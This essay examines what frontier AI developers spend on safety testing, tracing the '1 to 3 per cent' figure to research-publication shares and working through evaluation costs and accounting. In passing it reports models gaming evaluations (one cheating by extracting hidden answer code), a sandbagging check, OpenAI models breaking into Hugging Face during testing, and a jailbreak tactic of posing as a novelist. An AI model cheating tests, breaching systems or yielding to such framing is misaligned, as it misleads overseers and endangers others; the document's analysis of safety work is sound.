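# AI developers' spending on safety testing: commitment or defence against regulation?

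## Where the one-to-three-per-cent figure comes from

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before they release a model, they test it for dangers, such as whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon or whether its safeguards fail under pressure. Commentators sometimes say that this testing takes about one to three per cent of the companies' research and development (R&D) budgets. The companies may test because they want to know what they are about to release, or because visible testing helps persuade lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary.

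Much of the testing consists of evaluations, which are tests that a developer runs to a set procedure and scores. For example, a developer might give a model forty hacking exercises on an isolated network, with the same tools and time for each, and record how many it completes. Toby Shevlane, a Google DeepMind researcher who led an early paper on such tests, listed the questions they are meant to answer in Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023): "What are its risks? What can it do? What can it not do?"

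Red-teaming is less scripted. People or other software try to make a model behave harmfully, so that the developer learns of a fault before anyone else does. A red-teamer might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. If it refuses, the red-teamer might ask again while posing as a novelist who needs a realistic scene, then in another language, and note which version gets an answer.

Both kinds of test cost money and carry risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) covers the breach and describes how the sharply rising price of computing power is putting financial pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models.

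An R&D budget pays for creating new products and knowledge, which at a frontier developer means mainly researchers' salaries and the computing power ("compute") for experiments and training. The one-to-three-per-cent claim concerns only the share spent on safety testing. Companies often use "safety" more broadly to include research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it), as well as safeguards and monitoring. A percentage that covers all this work will be larger than one for testing alone.

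Since September 2023, companies have also published safety frameworks that state which dangers they test for and what they will do if a test finds one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more made the same promise later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one.

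### A figure without a document

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it spends one to three per cent of its R&D budget on safety testing, and no trade body, minister or witness before a legislature appears to have said so on the companies' behalf. In April 2025 a CBS reporter asked the AI labs mentioned in an interview with Geoffrey Hinton how much of their compute went to safety research. None gave a number, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Anthropic has since disclosed a share of about six per cent, measured in compute rather than money.

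The figure most likely comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in May 2024, which estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are on safety. An earlier version from October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, warned that humanity was putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and "far less into safety and mitigating harms", but gave no percentage. The estimate covers the world's research literature, and the article does not offer it as a measure of any company's spending.

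They cited two sources for it, both from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One is a short study by Toner and Acharya, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022); Acharya later became one of Bengio's co-authors. CSET had sorted the scientific literature into clusters of papers that cite one another. Toner and Acharya found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 per cent contained phrases such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning". They read titles and abstracts and removed the clusters that were mostly about something else, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total. That was 0.8 per cent of the more than 1.9 million papers in the database's predominantly AI clusters, and Toner and Acharya concluded that safety "may make up less than 1 percent" of AI research.

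They asked readers to treat the study as exploratory, with good reason. In their own samples, between 62 and 96 per cent of the papers in each cluster were relevant to safety. Weighting the clusters accordingly reduces the total to roughly 12,500 papers, or two thirds of one per cent, but the search also missed an unknown number of relevant papers in other clusters. Little of this literature resembles the testing of a frontier model before release. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as stickers that cause an image classifier to misread a stop sign. Another 2,252 papers were about robots that learn from and work with people. The clusters also date from before August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

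The other source is the research almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project. Its staff trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a database of some 260 million scholarly works. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from April 2024, reported about 30,000 such articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2 per cent of all AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The annual number of safety articles had roughly quadrupled over that period, but their share was still about 2 per cent because the rest of AI research was growing too.

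Neither estimate alone yields a ceiling of three per cent. Bengio and colleagues probably chose a range because the category is so vague. AI safety research has no settled definition, as ETO acknowledges, so its staff wrote a very broad one that includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as attacks on models. The share also varies considerably by the authors' country. Of 172,621 AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, 5 per cent concerned safety, against 1 per cent for China, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), a report on the ETO data.

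A narrower sample gives a much higher figure. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked only at generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and compared the output of five leading companies with that of six universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 9,439 papers, 1,178, or about 12 per cent, were on safety and reliability. Including reliability raises the share, as does the choice of institutions, which publish more on safety than most. Even so, 12 per cent is a better starting point than two for estimating the share of papers relevant to frontier developers.

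### Why a share of papers is not a share of money

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on R&D and publishes fifty papers, one of them on safety. Safety then accounts for two per cent of its papers. Its safety testing might cost $20 million (0.2 per cent of the budget) or $1 billion (ten per cent), and that share would be the same. A theoretical paper may cost a few months of one person's salary, while a large evaluation may need thousands of model runs and a team of biologists. Each counts as one publication, if the evaluation leads to a paper at all.

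Much safety testing ends in an internal report or a decision to delay a release rather than a published paper, and the ETO figures leave out all research that is not public. This affects the list on ETO's *AI safety* page of the companies that published most on safety between 2019 and 2024. The list includes Microsoft with 326 articles, IBM with 241 and the engineering firm Robert Bosch with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Their absence is not good evidence that Bosch spends more than either of them on finding out whether AI models are dangerous.

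*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study by the policy institute IAPS, found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Only nine were about safety evaluations.

Counting research on fairness and stop-sign stickers as safety research makes the share of papers too high as a guide to testing, and leaving out unpublished work makes it too low. The publication data don't show which effect is larger, so the 1 to 3 per cent figure cannot be used as an upper or lower bound on what companies spend.

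### The call for one third

The budget figure in the article by Bengio and colleagues is a demand that major technology companies and public funders devote at least one third of their AI R&D budgets to "ensuring safety and ethical use". They described this as comparable to the funding for AI capabilities, though exactly one third would leave twice as much for everything else.

The October 2023 version of the paper lists five problems that the money should help to solve. Developers need ways to oversee systems that can produce false but convincing output, and ways to make models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations. They need to understand models' inner workings, and to prepare for failures that so far exist only in theory, such as a model that feigns obedience. They also need risk evaluation to detect hazardous abilities early, and this is the only one of the five that is mainly safety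 testing. Setting "one to three per cent on testing" beside "one third on safety" therefore compares a part with a whole, and makes the shortfall look larger than the paper's own categories justify.

The proposal came out a week before the first international AI Safety Summit and called for laws as well as funding. Insurance Journal's report on it, dated 24 October 2023, noted that some companies had responded to calls for regulation by citing high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author, replied that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies.

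It is easy to lose track of what figures of this kind measure. By June 2024 Hinton was asking companies for 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources, to study how an AI might escape human control. That is a share of computing rather than of the R&D budget, and the purpose is narrower than safety and ethical use. BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), which reports this request, later describes it as "roughly a third" of computational resources "for safety testing". Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) similarly moves from a rough estimate of how many people work on safety to a comparison with the money going into more powerful systems.

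The one-to-three-per-cent claim could easily have come from a reader mixing up two figures about safety in the 2024 article, a percentage of publications and a fraction of R&D budgets. Someone who remembered the number from one and the unit from the other would come away with "one to three per cent of R&D". This is a conjecture, as no document shows anyone making that mistake, but it is a better one than that a company released the figure and left no trace of it.

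### Two explanations and what each predicts

Without a reliable figure for spending, the evidence of motive has to come from conduct. Commitment means that a company's leaders and staff want to find dangers and would pay to find them even if nobody outside were looking. Defence against regulation means that the company tests in order to get weaker rules, later rules or none. A company can have both motives. A researcher may run an evaluation because they are worried about the result, while a lobbyist cites the same evaluation to a legislator. The compute costs the same in either case, so a budget share of three per cent would fit either explanation. The motives can be distinguished in situations where they would lead a company to act differently.

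One such situation is expensive testing that outsiders cannot see. A committed company keeps paying for tests when they threaten to delay a launch, and it tests models that it uses only internally. A company on the defensive spends where lawmakers and journalists will notice, and cuts back when their attention moves on. Published promises only partly show which kind of company is making them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies have weakened key safety commitments as their models have grown more powerful. This suggests that commitment alone does not sustain the pledges, but a company can loosen a promise under pressure from rivals and still test as much as before.

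Openness to outside checking is easier to observe. A company that wants to know the truth about its models gains from letting in outside evaluators, who may find what its own staff missed. Shevlane's reasons for using them included accountability and vetting developers' safety claims. A company that mainly wants to look safe has more to lose from an evaluator it does not control. Companies vary in practice. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly for the range of its work with external testers. The labs' silence when CBS asked about compute is weak evidence in the other direction, because how a company divides its compute is also a commercial secret.

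The two explanations also imply different attitudes to binding rules. Testing takes time and money that a less careful rival can save, so a company that intends to test anyway should welcome a law that makes everyone do it. Hinton thought in 2024 that companies might accept even a very large safety requirement on those terms, telling BNN Bloomberg, "I'm not sure they would object if all of them had to do it." A company that tests to fend off regulation would support regulation in general but resist each specific bill. As of April 2025, the labs' record looked more like this second pattern. All of them told CBS News that they supported regulation in general, but they had mostly opposed lawmakers' proposals, and Hinton was by then complaining that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation.

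A company's position on a bill is ambiguous evidence of its motives, because a sincere company may oppose a law it thinks is badly drafted, and a cynical one may support rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The amendments a company asks for are more informative. A developer that accepts a duty to test but disputes the reporting deadline differs from one that wants the duty removed.

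## What safety testing consists of and what it costs

Developers have to pay for much the same series of jobs whatever their motive for testing, starting while a model is in training and continuing after release. Published prices vary enormously. Running one set of hacking exercises on a cheap model cost less than $2 in 2025, while a single secret software flaw to use in building a harder test can cost $100,000. Most of these prices come from academics and outside evaluators rather than developers, so they show what each kind of work costs but not what any company spends.

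### Choosing the dangers and building the tests

A developer first decides what to test for. Its staff describe how someone could use the model to cause serious harm, or how the model could cause it on its own. They also set thresholds, which are abilities that would require the company to strengthen its safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, as METR quotes it, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, the most common dangers were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's list also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

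The main expense in drawing up the list of dangers to test for is the time of specialists and senior staff, and most of this work carries over to the next model. The list's indirect cost is larger, because the developer must build a set of tests for each danger and run them on every new model.

Charitable grants give some idea of what it costs to build tests. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes a $500,000 grant to the research nonprofit FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. Another grant, of $200,000, pays for a six-month task force on manipulation at Apart Research.

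Tests of hacking ability can cost far more, because the strongest models already score highly on the routine ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Forty exercises with one flaw each would therefore cost $2 million to $4 million before any model attempted them. One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would save the purchase price but presumably put at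 risk the people whose software the model attacked.

Building tests is a recurring cost, though a developer need not replace every test for each new model. Tests become less useful as models improve, and the answers can get into training data. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A secret software flaw also becomes much less useful as a test once the software's maker publishes a fix. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a METR statement that it and other independent organisations are "struggling to build benchmarks fast enough".

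### Running the tests

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it lacked the right tools, clear instructions or enough time. Before testers conclude that a model is incapable of something dangerous, they try to draw out its full ability, a step they call elicitation. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include it.

Elicitation takes skilled staff to write the instructions and build the tools, and it can take a great deal of compute. Testers measure the compute in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and usually cap the number per task to limit the cost. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the caps did little harm in hacking tests for a long time, because many models got stuck early and a larger budget mostly added cost. That began to change in November 2025, and recent models could make good use of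 budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests in which its staff gave models the same tasks with progressively larger token budgets. Models solved around 8 per cent of the hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. One exercise was to break into a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete four times out of five. For the strongest models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget per task increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

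A low cap therefore both saves money and makes a model look safer. Outsiders cannot tell whether a low cap has made a model look safer unless the developer publishes the cap or, better, the scores at several budgets.

The cost of a high cap can be estimated from list prices. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that collects published evaluation costs, gives the price of Claude Opus 4.1 as $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. One attempt at one task using 30 million tokens would therefore cost between $450 and $2,250, depending on the mix of reading and writing. AISI estimates that work which takes a person a week needs billions of tokens, and one billion would cost at least $15,000. Discounts for text that the model has already read can reduce these sums considerably. A developer also pays less than the list price to run its own model,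 but the chips it uses for testing are unavailable for research or for customers.

Once the tests and tools are ready, software can run most of them without supervision, and many are still cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* put the cost of running Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, at $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1, at April 2025 prices. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps), spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than two dollars a run.

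Harder tasks cost more. *AutoformBench* (2026) reports that running nine models on its 341 mathematics tasks cost $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. Unsuccessful runs accounted for 62 per cent of that. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000, as the models kept trying for a total of 178,744 steps. These were not safety tests, but the same thing probably happens when a developer tests for dangerous abilities. Everyone hopes the model will fail at those tasks, so the most reassuring evaluations may be among the most expensive to run.

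One run per task is also weak evidence, because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Eight runs of each task would have raised the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. A developer may also need to repeat the tests on several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Running a benchmark as expensive as *AutoformBench* eight times on each of four checkpoints would cost about $450,000. These costs recur with every model. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, similarly estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

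### Paying for expert judgement

Some safety tests need human participants. A developer can run an uplift trial to find out whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Novices attempt a relevant task with the model's help, and the developer compares their results with those of people who worked without it. Anthropic used such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alongside automated tests of biological knowledge. The developer has to recruit and supervise participants, and pay specialists to design the task and mark the results. Developers also pay expert red-teamers, because someone trying to get dangerous biological instructions out of a chatbot needs to know enough to recognise a correct answer.

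Few prices are available for this work, but one safety study recorded the hours it took. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) tested how chatbots respond in conversations about mental health. The study made about 125,000 automated calls to models, but human evaluation was its largest cost. Writing a manual, training the reviewers, checking that they agreed and marking the conversations took 218 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work would have cost about $22,000. Testing that needs specialists in biological weapons would probably cost more per hour, because they are scarcer than reviewers of mental-health conversations.

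A developer can reuse the manual and perhaps the reviewers when it tests a new model, but the reviewers have to judge the new model's answers from scratch. The recurring cost of this kind of test therefore rises with the number of answers people have to read, and cheaper computing barely reduces it.

### What outside testers get, and who pays them

Developers also bring in third-party evaluators, whose work depends on what the developer lets them use. The Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of eight companies' models from 2025, recording how long testers had each model before release, whether the company limited their queries, and whether they could switch off safeguards. Switching off the safeguards lets testers learn what the model could do for someone who got past them, rather than how well the safeguards hold. The fullest access is to a "helpful-only" model, one that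 its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Query limits | Safeguards off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Not given | Yes, including a helpful-only or base model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Higher than for customers, but capped | Filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped | Yes, a helpful-only or base model |
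| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | None | Yes, a helpful-only or base model |

The indicator records that Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to AISI and to Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, but it does not record how long they had access. It has no entry on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Much of this information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey. xAI reported the longest access but did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot ask them what they managed to do with it. OpenAI reported a shorter period and named nine testers, including METR, AISI and its American counterpart. Those tests ended after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely, whereas xAI said its outside tests finished before its own staff began using its model widely.

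Query limits can restrict testing as much as the number of weeks testers get. Axios found that researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and reach the cap before they can run anything large. If the cap were a million tokens an hour, one attempt at AISI's 20-hour exercise, which takes 30 million tokens, would last 30 hours. Eight attempts at each of ten such exercises would take 100 days. Google DeepMind gave its testers at most five weeks, and some evaluators told Axios they now get only days.

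More recent accounts describe deeper access. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports having access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI still set the terms. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. They did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on confidential information. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

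Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, staff may have been using it for months. A tester with access only to the model also cannot check whether the company monitors it properly. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less access than employees, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September.

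The developer does not necessarily pay for any of this. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time, but METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, though companies give it access and free tokens. Donors cover METR's other costs. METR's *November 2025 progress report* estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That money pays for research as well as evaluations, but the part that goes into testing frontier models appears in no developer's budget.

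Safety evaluations can use a very large number of tokens. In March 2026 someone stole a key to the evaluator METR's account with a model developer and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's staff did not notice at first, partly because their own evaluations use so many tokens that odd errors and rate limits had become routine. The developer had donated the credits, so METR also received no bill that could have alerted its staff (METR, 2026).

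The same account shows what secure testing requires. METR keeps unreleased models and company secrets behind information barriers, away from most of its researchers. After the theft and a separate campaign by hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models, METR hired a head of security, planned to add a full-time engineer and bought more help from an outside firm. These costs are mostly the same whether an evaluator tests one model a year or ten.

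### Judging the results and testing again

Evaluations produce far more text than people can read. The system card, or report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 describes a check for sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test. Mowshowitz quotes the procedure in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests for dangerous abilities, covering two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for signs of refusal or deliberate error. A person who spent ten minutes on each would have needed 167 hours. Using a model saves that time, but the check depends on how well the model grades, and Anthropic called the check lightweight.

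METR's staff had a harder time estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to more than a year. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Repeating the same tests would not have resolved the uncertainty, because the problem was deciding what counted as a success.

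The largest published expense of this kind followed the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told a security conference it had used 3 million GPU hours on the investigation. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses a rate of $2.50 an hour for a common type of chip. At that rate, the investigation would have cost $7.5 million, about sixty times the cost of running *AutoformBench* on nine models. OpenAI's actual cost per hour may be quite different, but working out what had happened in one set of tests probably still cost more than many complete evaluations.

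When a test reveals a fault, the developer has to fix it and test again. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would refuse a direct request to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade users to endorse it. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. Measuring such an improvement requires running the tests before and after the change. A careful developer would also repeat tests the model had already passed, since fixing one fault can introduce another. Each round of fixes therefore repeats much of the cost of running and judging the tests, but little of the cost of building them.

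### Why delay can cost more than the tests

A finished model earns nothing while it waits for test results, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a model costs $300 million to train and will sell for six months before something better replaces it, each week of waiting uses up about $11.5 million of that investment, not counting lost profit. That is about 25 times the $450,000 it costs to run a hard benchmark eight times on four checkpoints.

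The comparison holds only if testing delays the release. A developer can run many tests during training or while engineers prepare the product for customers, and those tests don't delay the release. It can also shorten testing by paying to run tests in parallel or to hire more reviewers. Or it can use the model internally while outsiders are still testing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Internal use recovers some of the value lost to delay, but it exposes the company to any problems the tests have not yet found.

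Developers do sometimes accept delay. After a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had slowed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Neither appears to have published what this cost. The forgone revenue may have been larger than anything in their testing budgets, but it would not appear there because it is not spending. Conversely, a company that wants to spend less on safety can save far more by shortening the testing period than by buying fewer tests, and its testing budget might hardly change.

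### How cheaper tests can mean more testing and less spending

Automation has made some safety tests very cheap. *ORBIT* (2026) offers a framework for testing the safety of AI agents working together. A batch of 50 attempts at a coding task, with a second model monitoring for misbehaviour, cost about $41. The whole study cost $7,974, including runs left out of the paper.

Suppose a developer used to pay a team of experts $200,000 to attack each new model once. It now runs a $5,000 automated attack every week for twenty weeks. Its spending on testing falls by half, to $100,000, and also falls as a share of any given budget. The developer may well still be safer, because it can catch a fault in the week that training introduces it. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the experts would have found that the software misses.

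Developers can also make a test smaller. For simple question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. For agents, the best reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Safety testers also need more than a correct ranking. If a model gives dangerous help once in ten thousand conversations, discarding 99 per cent of the questions may not change its rank, but could easily remove the question that produces the dangerous answer.

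Prices also fall because the compute needed for a given ability gets cheaper soon after a model first shows it, as *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out, so last year's tests cost less to run this year. The newest abilities remain expensive to measure, but measuring them early gives some warning before they become cheap enough for many more people to use. A developer that tests only for familiar dangers can expect its costs to fall, while one that follows AISI and raises its cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens could spend up to twenty times as much on the same tasks.

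## How a safety share of R&D is calculated and checked

A safety share is a fraction:

safety share = spending classed as safety ÷ total spending

A company can change its safety share of R&D more than two hundredfold, without changing its tests or its budget, by choosing what to count in the numerator and the denominator.

### The top and the bottom of the fraction

The narrowest measure of safety spending includes only safety testing, from building the tests to judging the results. A broader measure adds safeguards such as classifiers, which are models that screen customers' conversations for dangerous requests. A still broader one adds research on alignment and interpretability. A company might also include security, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. However, the company would need much of that security anyway to protect its trade secrets.

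The smallest denominator in common use is the cost of final training runs, which produce the model versions a company releases. R&D compute also covers the experiments that lead up to those runs, the production of synthetic training data, and models that are never released. Total R&D spending adds mainly salaries. Total costs also include sales, administration, and the compute used to serve customers.

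Suppose a company spends $40 million on testing, $60 million on safeguards, $150 million on alignment and interpretability research, and $100 million on security. It spends $500 million on final training runs, $5 billion on R&D compute, and $8 billion on all R&D, and its total spending is $15 billion. These invented figures give sixteen possible safety shares.

| What the company counts as safety | Share of final training runs | Share of R&D compute | Share of all R&D | Share of all costs |
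|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only ($40 million) | 8% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Testing and safeguards ($100 million) | 20% | 2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| The same plus alignment and interpretability ($250 million) | 50% | 5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| The same plus security ($350 million) | 70% | 7% | 4.4% | 2.3% |

Four of the sixteen fall between 1 and 3 per cent, and none of those four is for testing alone.

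Some of these percentages are not true shares, because the safety spending in the numerator is not part of the total in the denominator. The cost of a final training run does not include the tests that follow it, so a company could in principle spend 150 per cent as much on testing as on final runs. A classifier that screens customers' conversations is a cost of serving customers, and dividing it by R&D spending mixes two budgets. A company would look best if it counted the salaries of safety staff in the numerator but left everyone else's out of the denominator. To avoid these mismatches, the denominator has to include everything counted in the numerator.

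### A worked example: OpenAI in 2024

The best-known breakdown of a frontier developer's R&D compute spending is an outside estimate by Epoch AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

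One per cent of $5 billion is $50 million and three per cent is $150 million, which are 10 and 30 per cent of the $500 million spent on final training runs. A critic who says that a company spends 2 per cent on safety and a spokesperson who says 20 per cent could therefore both be describing the same $100 million. These percentages are hypothetical and are not evidence of what OpenAI spent on safety.

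The $5 billion is itself uncertain. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute, "amortized" (spread over several years' accounts), and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Training and research add up to only $4 billion, but the $1 billion for research may be just one year's share of a larger outlay, which could explain some or all of the difference. If the total were $4 billion, one to three per cent would be $40 million to $120 million.

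Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu put this spending at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. They estimate that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. One to three per cent of R&D compute would then be $1.4 million to $4.2 million at MiniMax, equal to 4 to 13 per cent of its spending on final runs. At Z.ai it would be $2.2 million to $6.5 million, or 8 to 24 per cent of spending on final runs. Converting a share of R&D compute into a share of final-run spending, or the reverse, therefore requires the company's own ratio between the two.

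That ratio can depend heavily on a single guess. Denain and Wu had too little information to pin down the cost of training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, so they estimated it at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final training runs from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent.

The safety share also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI had spent $100 million on testing in both years, its share would have fallen from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Testing also tends to bunch up before a release, so a figure for a single week could be well above or below the average for the year. One example is the 6 per cent of R&D compute that Anthropic attributed to safety work for 13 to 20 July 2026, according to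 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

A share of compute also differs from a share of money. An uplift trial uses very little compute, even if its participants and biologists cost a lot. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a share of compute does not directly measure its whole safety effort.

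Even compute can be measured in different units, such as chip-hours or calculations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because jobs fail or wait for one another, so an hour of chip time produces fewer calculations in an experiment. If safety work consists mostly of small jobs, its share of chip-hours will be larger than its share of calculations.

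### Work that serves both safety and capability

Much of what developers do makes a model both safer and more useful. After its first stage of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers then train it to follow instructions. The resulting model is both easier to control and the product that customers pay for. For example, it will generally obey an instruction to keep medical records private.

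Suppose a company spends $5 billion on R&D compute, including $100 million on work that is purely for safety and $100 million on teaching models to follow instructions. Its safety share is 2 per cent if it excludes the instruction work, 3 per cent if it counts half of it, and 4 per cent if it counts all of it. All three are defensible, so a published percentage is of little use unless the company also explains how it counted such work.

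Testing is easier to classify than training, but it also has both safety and commercial uses. The same hacking exercises show how dangerous a model is and whether the engineers' latest changes made it better at programming. The tools that testers build to draw out a model's full abilities might later go into the product.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a strict rule for treating safety work under laws that apply only to models whose development used more than a certain amount of money or compute. If safety work counted towards such a threshold, developers who wanted to stay under it would have a reason to do less of that work. The paper therefore proposes to exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society and which do not also make the model more capable. Its examples are removing child sexual abuse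 material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Teaching a model to follow instructions in general would presumably not qualify.

The developer would have to justify each exemption in writing, in enough detail for an auditor to check. This matters because the exemption gives companies an incentive to label projects generously. Each project that a company reclassifies as safety brings the company further below the legal threshold and raises any safety share it publishes.

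Casper and colleagues also show how a narrow count can shrink the R&D total by which safety spending is divided. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended counting only end-to-end training and excluding discarded branches of development. Its advice concerned thresholds in laws, but applying it to a safety share would remove most of the R&D total.

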